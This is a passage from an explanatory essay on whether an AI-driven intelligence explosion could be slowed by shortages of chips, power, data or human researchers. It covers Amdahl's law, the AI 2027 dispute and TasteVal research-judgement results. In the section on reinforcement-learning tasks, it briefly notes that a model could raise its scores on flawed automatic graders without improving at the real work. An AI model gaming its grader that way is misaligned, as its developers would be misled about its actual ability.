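Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a much larger gap.

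The cause of the chip shortage is also changing. Huawei is currently short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to ease this shortage by 2028, but by then Nvidia's chips will deliver about nine times as much computing power per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, up from nearly three times in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

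In the United States, by contrast, companies can buy the best chips, but sites with a large power connection, permits and equipment are scarce. A server shortage like Anthropic's could come from a lack of either chips or power. Delivered chips sitting in storage until a site is connected would suggest that electricity is the bottleneck, while empty racks in finished, powered halls would suggest a chip shortage.

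### When software gains run out

Hardware improves more slowly than software, but it could sustain acceleration for longer, and it gives progress more room before reaching physical limits. Forethought roughly estimates a 50 percent chance that progress accelerates with the software loop alone, 75 percent if AI also improves chip technology, and 90 percent if AI and robots build the chips too.

In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, software rapidly improves about a thousandfold before progress slows, and hardware later brings a second, slower acceleration. The gap between the two accelerations would depend partly on when companies started building new chip factories. Factories ordered as soon as software progress took off might open not long after it slowed, but if companies waited until software gains had run out, the chips would take years to arrive.

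Combining the loops also helps because advances in one field can make research in another more productive, so two fields can accelerate together even if neither could alone. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) sets this out mathematically.

Suppose software gets 10 percent better. To keep growing at the same percentage rate, it must then gain 10 percent more each month than before. But if better software raises the monthly gain by only 8 percent, because ideas are getting harder to find, the growth rate falls. Suppose the same is true of chips.

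The two fields can also help each other, because better chips run more AI software researchers and better software produces better AI chip designers. Suppose a 10 percent improvement in either field also adds 3 percent to the other's monthly gains. Once both fields are 10 percent better, each one's monthly gains are about 11 percent larger. That is more than the 10 percent needed, so both accelerate.

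Progress in chips and progress in software each have to speed up the other. If better chips sped up software research but people still did all the chip design, chip progress would slow down as before, and software progress would eventually slow down too.

Davidson and colleagues extend this to the whole economy, where higher output also pays for more research and more chips. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column on the paper, they calculate that growth becomes explosive, in the strict sense of reaching infinity in finite time, once AI performs 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in producing final goods, because hardware research has had much weaker diminishing returns.

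The 13 percent figure is surprisingly low, and it depends on a formula in which tasks that only people can do never become a severe bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but they find that AI can overcome them by automating new tasks fast enough. Even after the threshold is crossed, the explosion could take many decades if the loops are only just strong enough. It takes less than six years in a simple simulation with all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere automated, but that simulation leaves out the bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. The column also lists physical limits on building compute among the factors that will determine whether the explosion happens and how fast.

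*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes some of these delays. As AI automates more work in the model, the economy grows and invests more in AI, but the model limits how quickly capital can expand. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth surges more easily in the model than they expected, and that the results support much larger investments in AI.

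In *Comments from Ryan*, a review of the model, Ryan Greenblatt thinks it represents how AI revenue pays for new chip factories better than earlier models do. His main objection is that the model in effect ignores superhuman AI. For example, as far as he could tell from about three hours with the paper, it doesn't account for AI that could greatly speed up factory construction, or perhaps bypass the existing chip industry with something like nanotechnology.

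This omission probably matters little over the first year of an explosion, because even a very capable AI would have to start with existing factories, machines and power lines. It could matter enormously over a decade, because the forecast would then depend on whether a new factory still takes years to build.

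## Could a shortage of data slow or stop the process?

AI models learn from examples, so better algorithms and more chips may achieve little without the right examples. Davidson distinguishes three kinds of shortage in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*.

A company's data falls short in quantity if the company needs more of the kind it already has, such as programming exercises of the same difficulty. The data falls short in quality if the examples show the right skill at too low a level, and in coverage if they don't show the skill at all. For instance, a company might have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no step-by-step record of how an analyst builds one.

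### Running out of text

The best-known forecast of a data shortage, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), compares the amount of text people have published with the amount AI developers use. It estimates that the searchable web holds about 510 trillion tokens, although the figure could be anywhere from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is too poor to be worth training on, but a model can learn from good text several times. After adjusting for both, the paper estimates the useful stock at around 300 trillion tokens.

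In 2024, the largest training datasets had about 10 trillion tokens, and Villalobos and colleagues found that datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years, or around 2028. New writing makes little difference, since the stock probably grows by no more than 10 percent a year. The projection ranges from 2026 to 2032. The date comes earlier if companies train small models on unusually large amounts of text, which makes the finished models cheaper to run.

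Forecast dates like these can change a lot. According to Epoch AI, the 2022 version of the forecast had high-quality text running out by 2024. Running out of new text also wouldn't end progress, because developers could still find better ways to use the text they have. Chan and colleagues conclude only that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support the current rate of progress.

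Davidson thinks the quantity of data hardly matters for a software intelligence explosion. Better software means reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in each experiment. A company with a fixed stock of chips couldn't keep increasing its training data by orders of magnitude anyway, because it wouldn't have the compute to process that much data.

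### Learning from checkable tasks

AI developers have also found a source of training data that depends much less on published text. They give a model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a calculation or a program that must pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, and the attempts are synthetic data, which is training data that AI produces. Much of AI's recent progress in mathematics and coding has come from this method.

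Reinforcement learning needs a large supply of environments, which are tasks that each come with software for the model to work in and a way to score the result. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments* (Barber and Denain, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in one year. According to *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026), an engineer at Mechanize, which sells environments to AI developers, spends a week on each one to fix a single weakness observed in a leading model.

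So the shortage has partly moved from text to good tasks. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs also builds environments, says the work depends heavily on scarce human experts and warns that anyone who tries to do it too quickly will "just produce slop" (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, in the AI publication Transformer).

AI can write tasks too, but *AutoGym* (2026) reports that tasks written by a language model in one pass often only sound hard, and that a model of similar ability can solve them. Automatic grading can also be wrong. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass it on SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark. A model could keep improving its score on such tasks without improving as much at the real work.

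### Where each shortage would matter

Davidson expects AI progress to go through three phases. First, AI reaches human level at AI research. Second, a software intelligence explosion happens inside the data centre. Third, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy. The table gives his judgement of each shortage in each phase.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
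| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from training larger models on text | Already reduces these gains | May require data on many parts of research work, if skills transfer poorly |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve beyond the level of human experts | Human writing doesn't cover the techniques that AI invents |
| Use across the economy | No separate judgement | No separate judgement | AI lacks data on most jobs, but learns quickly once it has some |

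He thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay the first phase. Computer code is abundant, but few records show how a good researcher chooses an experiment. If practice on one kind of research task doesn't help much with others, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build training environments for most parts of the job.

Reed expects this to take years. He told Transformer that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, gathering enough data would take months. The first attempt to train on it would fail, and developers would need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data.

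Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Data came up as a limiting factor in five interviews and compute in eleven. This is weak evidence about which matters more, because the researchers weren't asked to rank the two.

### Techniques that nobody has written about

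Davidson counts the software explosion as starting when a company would make about as much progress using only its AI systems as using only its human researchers. He expects AI's abilities to be very uneven at that point. In his view, AI will be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the researchers, but it will probably still need far more examples to learn something new. Forethought estimates that today's language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime.

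This weakness matters little where examples are plentiful. A model can learn about the transformer, its own design, from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs. But if AI invents a replacement for the transformer, nobody will have written about the new design, so the next model may understand it less well than earlier models understood the old one. AI could then be worse than people at using the techniques it invented, even while matching them at using older ones. Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax".

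One remedy is to put AI's own paper about the invention into the next model's training data, though a single paper doesn't help much if the model needs thousands of varied examples. AI could write those too, but that takes compute, and models often learn less effectively from AI-written text than from human text. The company could also avoid unfamiliar techniques, but then it would miss some of the best ones.

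AI's disadvantage with new techniques should disappear once it can learn from as few examples as people do. It might eventually have an advantage, because people would have little experience with a new technique and thousands of copies of an AI could practise it at once.

Before that happens, the tax could get worse, because the first few inventions would make only a small part of the human literature out of date, while later ones would do the same to most of it. This can't continue forever, since eventually no relevant human literature would be left to go out of date.

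### Better data than experts can produce

Davidson's other main constraint is data quality. Today, companies improve their data largely by collecting what people already know or have made. They filter out bad text, build environments in which AI has to reproduce existing software, and pay professionals to demonstrate their work. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models.

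An AI that is better than every expert can't improve much by copying experts. It needs training examples better than any that exist, which companies would probably make by having AI think for a long time about each one. The next model can then learn to produce work of that quality more quickly. Making examples this way uses scarce compute that companies don't need when they can ask an expert.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A mathematician can set a problem they can't solve and still recognise a correct solution. Companies already train models on tasks like this, so the level of the best experts isn't an absolute ceiling. Davidson also points out that data in many areas has been approaching expert level for some time. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect of a data shortage is probably small.

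He would be surprised if the two constraints together made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He bases this on his own judgement, not on measurements.

### Does the handicap stay the same?

Forethought argues that these constraints would delay acceleration without ending it. Once AI has surpassed human experts, it has no better human data to learn from. This makes each further improvement harder, but it hinders later improvements no more than the first. The shortage would therefore be a constant slowdown, and each improvement could still take less time than the last.

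Suppose three successive steps would take 12, 8 and 5 months without a data shortage. The table shows what happens if the shortage multiplies each step's length by a fixed or growing factor.

| Handicap at each step | 1st step | 2nd step | 3rd step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| Always 1.5 times as long | 18 | 12 | 7.5 |
| 1.5, 1.8 and 2.2 times as long | 18 | 14.4 | 11 |
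| 1.5, 2.5 and 4 times as long | 18 | 20 | 20 |

To cancel the acceleration here, the handicap has to grow by 50 percent between the first two steps and by 60 percent between the next two. The argument therefore depends on whether good data gets harder to produce at each step, and how quickly. Although human data is missing at every step, the handicap could still grow, because replacing that data could take more work each time.

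Some evidence suggests that a shortage of data could become a greater handicap. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* cites Epoch AI's observation that records of models' attempts at tasks are getting about five times longer each year. Mechanize calculates that a model may soon use 500,000 tokens per attempt. At 64 attempts per task and $15 per million tokens, one round of practice on a task would cost $480, and five rounds would cost $2,400.

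If attempts became another five times longer at the same price per token, the total would be $12,000. A company with a fixed stock of chips would then have to train its models on fewer tasks, unless the models became cheaper to run. Better software does make them cheaper to run, so the problem grows only if attempts get longer faster than the cost per token falls. Mechanize also sells environments, so it has an interest in persuading customers that buying cheap ones wastes money.

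There is evidence that AI can keep making suitable tasks as it improves. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several systems that adjust their own difficulty. GenEnv encourages its task generator to produce tasks that the model solves at close to a target rate. PAIRED looks for tasks on which one AI agent does much better than another, so that the tasks are hard but possible to learn. If such methods keep working beyond the level of human experts, the handicap could stay constant or shrink. But they mostly show that AI can make tasks of the right difficulty, and a model may still learn nothing useful from a difficult task.

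The history of software progress is the best reason to expect a growing handicap. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data has had a far larger effect than most recent algorithmic improvements. An experiment published on Dwarkesh Patel's website, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, supports this for small models. It combined each year's publicly known training methods with each year's public datasets. From 2019 to 2025, better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

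Most of these datasets were different selections from the same archive of web pages. The selections improved each year, but selecting more carefully from a fixed archive can produce only limited gains. When those gains run out, past trends will overstate what further research can achieve.

If the gains from data stopped, *r*, the returns to research effort, could fall by about half. In the experiment, methods alone improved efficiency by 24 percent a year, compared with 57 percent for methods and data together. Without the gains from data, efficiency would grow about half as fast even if research effort kept growing as before, so *r* might fall from 1.4 to 0.7, for example. Davidson accepts the same reasoning for algorithms that work better at larger scale, and says that a fall in *r* of this size could very plausibly block a software explosion.

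He would presumably reply that a shortage of data won't stop the gains, because AI can construct new data using more resources. If the resources needed are a fixed multiple of today's, *r* stays the same and every step is slowed equally. If each doubling of research effort improves the data less than the last, *r* falls and the slowdown grows.

The experiment is also a limited guide to the largest models. They have the capacity to learn from both mediocre and good text, so careful selection may matter less for them. The experiment also left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning, which have driven much of the recent progress. Ryan Greenblatt notes that AI researchers could greatly speed up the search for better datasets, since much of it consists of testing different selections to see which works best. But a faster search would also use up the remaining gains sooner.

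The value of *r* might even rise. If data has been getting gradually harder to improve as it approached the level of human experts, past estimates of progress already include a growing drag. That drag might stop growing once AI passes that level. Davidson thinks a single sudden slowdown is more likely, because collecting good data and constructing it are such different activities.

An equal handicap seems plausible for research tasks whose results can be checked reliably with few resources, but nobody has shown that it holds as AI moves beyond human experts. Companies could test it by recording how much compute and expert time they use on data for each equal gain in efficiency. If this amount rises faster than their AI systems' capacity to do the work, the handicap is growing. They could also compare how well each new model uses old techniques with how well it uses ones invented too recently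 to appear in its training data. If the gap widens from one model to the next, that would mean the paradigm tax is rising.

### Fields where answers come slowly

An AI that was excellent at AI research would still lack data on most other jobs. Davidson thinks it could catch up quickly because learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the learning algorithm AlphaZero mastered both games. The transformer, developed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. Companies could therefore develop an efficient learning algorithm on some digital tasks, check that it works on very different ones, and then use it in the wider economy.

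These examples show that an algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it can learn quickly in all of them. AlphaZero could play enormous numbers of games against itself, with exact rules and a clear result each time. Humans are a better example of efficient learning. Transformer notes that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, though the teenager already has many years of experience with how things move.

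If AI learned as efficiently as people, collecting data on a job wouldn't take long. A thousand workers wearing cameras would record about 300 years of experience in four months. Some companies would refuse to share their data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. Davidson replies that AI developers could pay these companies very well or train a version of the AI that only they could use. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

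Reed objects that for most tasks the necessary data doesn't exist, and that even a very efficient algorithm can't learn without data. For example, the internet is full of advice about negotiating but has few records of what negotiators did at each step. Cameras could supply some of those records, but not information that doesn't exist until someone acts, such as whether customers will buy a product that nobody has sold before.

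A shortage of data is a better argument against a rapid spread of broad capabilities than against progress in AI research. As Chan and colleagues point out, AI agents can quickly test a change to an AI system and see whether it speeds up their own progress. Mathematics also provides quick feedback when a computer can check a proof. Chan and colleagues expect that advances in biology may depend more on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback.

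If a programming test takes ten seconds, an AI can try something, learn from the result and try again more than 8,000 times a day. If an experiment on living cells takes two weeks, it can do this only 26 times a year. A laboratory could run a thousand experiments at once, but none of them could build on the others' results. Noise adds to the delay, since halving the random error in an average takes four times as many measurements.

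Safety can also limit how fast AI learns. Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars, which learned in a similar way to AlphaZero, through repeated practice. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades because developers couldn't let them learn freely from mistakes on public roads.

Accurate simulations would let AI practise faster in fields like these. But to know that a simulated cell behaves like a real one, biologists would first have to compare the two in the laboratory, which they could do only as fast as real cells grow.

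## What if some research tasks resist automation?

A company could have plenty of chips and data and still need people for the parts of its research that AI can't yet do well. The pace of the research would then depend on those people. A formula from computer engineering shows how much even a small share of human work can limit the overall pace.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. For research, his law is:

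overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the original time that goes into tasks AI can speed up, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes them. For example, a project might take 90 days of coding and 10 days of deciding what to test. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is about 5.3 times faster overall. Even if the coding took no time, the decisions would still take 10 days, so the project can go at most ten times faster.

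| Share of work AI can't speed up | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Rest goes 1,000 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

A remaining 1 percent hardly matters while AI makes everything else ten times faster, but it cuts a thousandfold speed-up to 91.

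The law can be too optimistic because it assumes that people are available to make decisions whenever a project needs them. In a company with many projects, the few people who are good at deciding may already be busy all day. Faster coding then doesn't help unless the former coders can take over some of the decisions.

It can also be too pessimistic, because it assumes the work stays the same. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger computers tend to tackle bigger problems. In the example, AI could use the original 90 days to write ten times as much code for the same 10 days of decisions. How much that helps depends on whether more code per decision leads to more discoveries.

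### The AI 2027 dispute

In the April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research and soon surpasses people at everything. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which supports the scenario, estimates how much AI would speed up algorithmic progress at four milestones if training compute did not grow. The last column of the table applies Amdahl's law to these estimates.

| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Most work that AI could leave at human speed |
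|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years, or none if it is already a superhuman researcher | 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | 0.4% |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | 2,000 | | 0.05% |

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast, AI does more than a century of human research in about a year. They stressed that the forecast relied heavily on intuition, and a new model replaced it in December 2025.

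The blogger Steve Newman called the scenario a bet against Amdahl's law. He pointed out that building a model also involves work such as cleaning data, designing tests and managing training runs. Suppose AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the work, and AI can't speed up ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so research can go at most 100 times faster, however good AI is at the other 190.

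The forecasters had anticipated a version of this objection. They argued that progress could more than double if AI chose much better experiments, even if carrying out experiments took half of researchers' time and got no faster. Newman replied that this argument works when progress is the product of two factors, but that some activities can't make up for others.

Ryan Greenblatt replied by imagining a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster than people. He assumed that mathematics needs no computing power, and expected progress to be more than a thousand times faster. Mathematics, too, involves many different activities, but the copies could do all of them, so none would stay at human speed.

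The same is true of the superhuman AI researcher, which Kokotajlo and Lifland define as an AI that can do the best human researcher's job 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as there are human researchers. Even if it were only slightly better than people at the ten awkward activities, it would still do them 30 times faster.

Newman largely accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, but the milestone covers everything people do to produce better models. He withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, but still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe.

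Greenblatt's argument holds only once AI can do every necessary task. An AI that writes superb code but still needs people for ten other activities hasn't reached the milestone. Under this definition, tasks that resist automation delay the milestone rather than slow progress after it, and Newman says he might now expect reaching it to take longer. The mathematicians also don't have to wait for experiments to run, as AI researchers do. Greenblatt agrees that compute could be a very important bottleneck for AI research, and thinks the main question is how much more AI could learn from the same amount of compute.

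### Working around the people who remain

The dispute is therefore about whether people will have to keep doing some necessary tasks for long, and whether companies can reorganise their research to need less of that work.

Greenblatt expects few research tasks to resist automation. He thinks researchers can quickly learn almost any important expertise outside machine learning and software engineering on the job, except perhaps collecting data from people. Newman suspects the list is much longer, but knew of no public attempt to write it down in full.

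Lifland argues that AI will not become good at coding long before it becomes good at judgement. Someone who spends months on a piece of software has to make many vague decisions, most of which no automatic test can grade. An AI that could do such projects would already have much of the judgement that research needs. This argument is plausible for long projects, but AI could speed up coding enormously by doing thousands of short tasks while people still make the larger decisions.

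Newman notes that more and faster AI researchers don't help if their work is too poor to use. But if it's only somewhat worse than a human's, a company can often compensate by running more experiments. Suppose 30 percent of a good researcher's experiments produce something useful, compared with 10 percent of an AI's. The company can still replace the researcher if it runs three times as many experiments. The AI's poorer judgement then increases the compute the company needs, which is a much more serious problem if its chips are already fully occupied.

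Kokotajlo and Lifland describe how a company might reorganise around a superhuman coder, assuming that coding becomes about 100 times faster while people still choose most of the experiments. Teams would no longer leave chips idle while they write code, so the company could give all its chips to the most valuable project for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Running smaller experiments might add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and catching bugs and stopping failed experiments early might add another 1.2 to 2. With two smaller adjustments, the combined speedup is about 5.8, which they round down to 5.

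Under Amdahl's law, a hundredfold speed-up of coding would make research five times faster only if coding took about 81 percent of the time. Reorganising the work could give the same speed-up with a smaller share, but the estimate multiplies guessed factors, which can easily exaggerate the total. When Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for the superhuman AI researcher, they got a speed-up of 417, considered it too high, and chose 25 instead, based mainly on surveys of researchers. They acknowledge that this is a reason to suspect that the fivefold estimate is also too high.

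The share of work left to people can also shrink. If it falls from 10 percent of the original work to 5 percent and then 2.5 percent, the maximum speed-up rises from 10x to 20x and then 40x. Hard tasks therefore slow research at every stage, but they stop it from accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining work too slowly.

### Growth spurts

Amdahl's law describes the time research takes, but similar arithmetic applies to the AI systems that research improves. It explains the growth spurts described earlier, in which AI improves only one of two necessary processes. If the compute costs of the two add up, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, then:

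1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

*A* is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If AI can improve only the second, *A* can never exceed A₁.

Acceleration ends well before *A* reaches that limit. When the second process accounts for a share *w* of the total cost, making it 1 percent more efficient makes the whole system only about *w* percent more efficient. As *w* shrinks, each improvement weakens the loop through AI and also adds less to overall efficiency. With the growth equation used earlier for diminishing returns, the condition for acceleration becomes:

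(1 − β) + λ·w − (1 − w) > 1

With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, progress accelerates only while *w* is above 87.5 percent. The table shows when the acceleration ends for two starting shares.

| Second process's share of cost at the start | Overall gain when acceleration ends | Largest possible overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.25-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 12.5-fold | 100-fold |

If AI could improve both processes equally, progress would keep accelerating with the same λ and β. A component that AI can't improve can therefore end an explosion while it is still only an eighth of the cost.

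A process can also reach a limit of its own. The low-level chip code, for example, can at most become twice as fast. An early acceleration that comes mostly from such processes is therefore likely to be short.

### Which tasks do researchers expect to be hard?

For the interview study described earlier, Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 25 took part. Eleven were current or former staff of frontier AI companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The team found participants through publications, conference workshops, personal contacts and recommendations from other participants. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered how AI might automate AI research, what could hold this automation back and what risks it would bring.

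Sixteen of the interviews covered possible constraints. Besides compute and data, participants discussed how capable AI has to be before it can keep improving without people. One researcher at a frontier company thought the crucial step was for a model to evaluate its own answers, after which human time would no longer be a major constraint.

Fifteen participants distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. This group included optimists and sceptics. Some described the missing ability as creativity or research taste, but two argued that AI can already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling which ones are good.

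One doctoral student gave a reason why recognising exceptional research ideas may be hard to automate. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Even experts with decades of experience find it hard to recognise the exceptional ideas in advance, so there is little reliable data for training a model to do it.

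In interviews, most researchers at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People inside the companies know more about unreleased systems, but they also have a commercial interest in believing in rapid progress. Participants at the companies said that people who believe in rapid progress often leave academia to join them. The interviews alone can't show which group is right.

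The sample is small and wasn't random, and only one of the three authors sorted the answers into themes. The study is better evidence of which obstacles researchers see than of how many researchers share each view. The interviews also date from 2025, so they can't reflect newer models.

### Measuring research judgement

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of what those researchers expected to be hard. It gave AI models eight research problems, including how to select training data and how to make a model resist hostile prompts. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, but it couldn't write the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 ran the experiments for every participant, so programming skill gave no advantage.

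Each attempt could use one Nvidia H100 chip for 40 hours, spread over at most five days. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem under the same limits, without AI help in choosing experiments. The best expert attempt on each problem was used as the standard.

The main measure compares how much compute a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. If the expert needed 20 hours of compute and the model needed 10, the model was twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an attempt by an expert.

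This is direct evidence against the view that research judgement as a whole will resist automation for long. The ability is also valuable to a company short of experimental compute, because an AI that gets the same result in half as many hours has the same effect as doubling the speed of the chips.

The trend is less clear. The efficiency of the leading models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, but their final scores relative to the experts' kept doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. Both can be true if scores rise steeply at first and then level off. Once an expert's progress has nearly stopped, a slightly better choice of experiments can save many hours but add little to the final score. The three-month doubling therefore doesn't mean the quality of AI's research is doubling every three months.

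### What eight tasks leave out

Every model in TasteVal received a problem that someone else had chosen. In real research, deciding which problem to work on may matter more than choosing good experiments. A researcher who tunes an old design efficiently can achieve less than one who clumsily tests a much better design.

The problems also came with a clear score, which usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The fall isn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts never tried this harder version, so they might have done worse too. The result still suggests that some of AI's advantage depends on knowing exactly what to optimise.

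Experts also seemed better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated an experiment, and later ignored gains smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. This weakness might do more harm in frontier research, where a company could build a lucky result into a very large training run.

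None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts invented nothing either. About 20 percent of their submissions tuned a known method, 72 percent combined published ones, and 8 percent modified one. The AI results are therefore only weak support for the participants who thought that AI can't produce original ideas. The limit of one chip and 40 hours probably favours recombining what already works, so we can't infer much from these results about whether AI could invent something as important as the transformer.

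Eight problems are also a small sample. The models' efficiency relative to the experts often differed by orders of magnitude between problems, so a different eight could have produced a noticeably different average. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the problems secret to stop developers from training on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the problems represent frontier research.

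There is less evidence on choosing between research projects. Anthropic built a test called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that human researchers agree with its labels 77 percent of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 percent, and random guessing would score about 50 percent. With only 92 pairs, the model's score is hard to distinguish from luck. The test also measures agreement with experts, whose first opinions hardly agreed with each other, and nobody carried out the projects to see which were better. An AI with better judgement than the experts could therefore get a low score.

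### How much difference would the remaining people make?

Jaffe and Sherburn also combined their results with the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In that model's original calculation, more capable AI speeds up research only by making AI researchers more productive. TasteVal adds a second effect, which is that AI with better judgement also learns more from each experiment.

If AI runs the whole research process, the two effects together make algorithmic progress self-sustaining for most of the returns to better researchers that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the research budget still goes to human researchers, this holds only for the upper half of those values. It doesn't hold for any of them once experiments take more than about 30 percent of the budget. Based on spending estimates, OpenAI probably spent more than that share on experiments in 2024, although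 running AI researchers may since have taken a larger share.

Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations. The calculations assume that AI's judgement improves as fast in frontier research as on TasteVal, although frontier experiments are much larger and many run at the same time. Still, they show that excellent AI judgement may not be enough while people remain a large part of the research process.

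A company could test whether human judgement is a bottleneck by letting AI choose the experiments in some randomly selected projects and people choose them in others, with the same compute for each. If the human-led projects made more progress, and new models didn't narrow the gap, judgement would be limiting how much research the company could automate. If the AI-led projects did as well but the company still progressed no faster, something else would be holding it back. The test should also compare how well AI and people choose which projects to pursue, since an AI could answer research questions well and still pick the wrong ones.

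## Can a very large AI workforce coordinate its research?

According to Chan and colleagues, once AI systems match expert researchers at roughly today's running costs, one frontier company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These companies now employ thousands of researchers, so the workforce would grow about a thousandfold. Research would speed up much less, because researchers get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results.

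### What a thousandfold workforce could achieve

Suppose ten teams are looking for a better learning algorithm. Some will try the same idea, and finding it a second time is worth almost nothing. Other ideas build on an earlier result, so nobody can start on them until it exists. The teams also have to keep up with each other's findings, which gets harder as their number grows. Ten teams form 45 pairs, while 10,000 form about 50 million.

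Someone must also check each finding before others build on it. Say 1,000 researchers each propose a change to a model, and ten of the changes help. A quick test passes all ten, but also 2 percent of the rest. About 30 changes pass, and two-thirds of them are useless.

The exponent λ in the growth equation used earlier for diminishing returns covers all of these losses. The pace of progress is proportional to research labour raised to the power λ.

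| λ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Labour needed for a tenfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.6 | 63 times | 46 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 100 times |
| 0.3 | 8 times | 2,150 times |

Nobody has measured λ well. Forethought uses 0.6 in its simulations of a software intelligence explosion and says it knows of no good evidence for the value. It then halves the exponent to 0.3 because it attributes half of software progress to labour and half to experimental compute.

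A single value of λ also probably doesn't hold for workforces of every size. If λ is 0.3, 1,000 researchers achieve as much as 500 who do everything 23 percent faster, which is plausible. But they achieve only as much as one researcher who does everything eight times faster, which seems far too little for a whole company. A value that fits today's companies may therefore be wrong for a workforce of millions.

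### Trammell's ceiling

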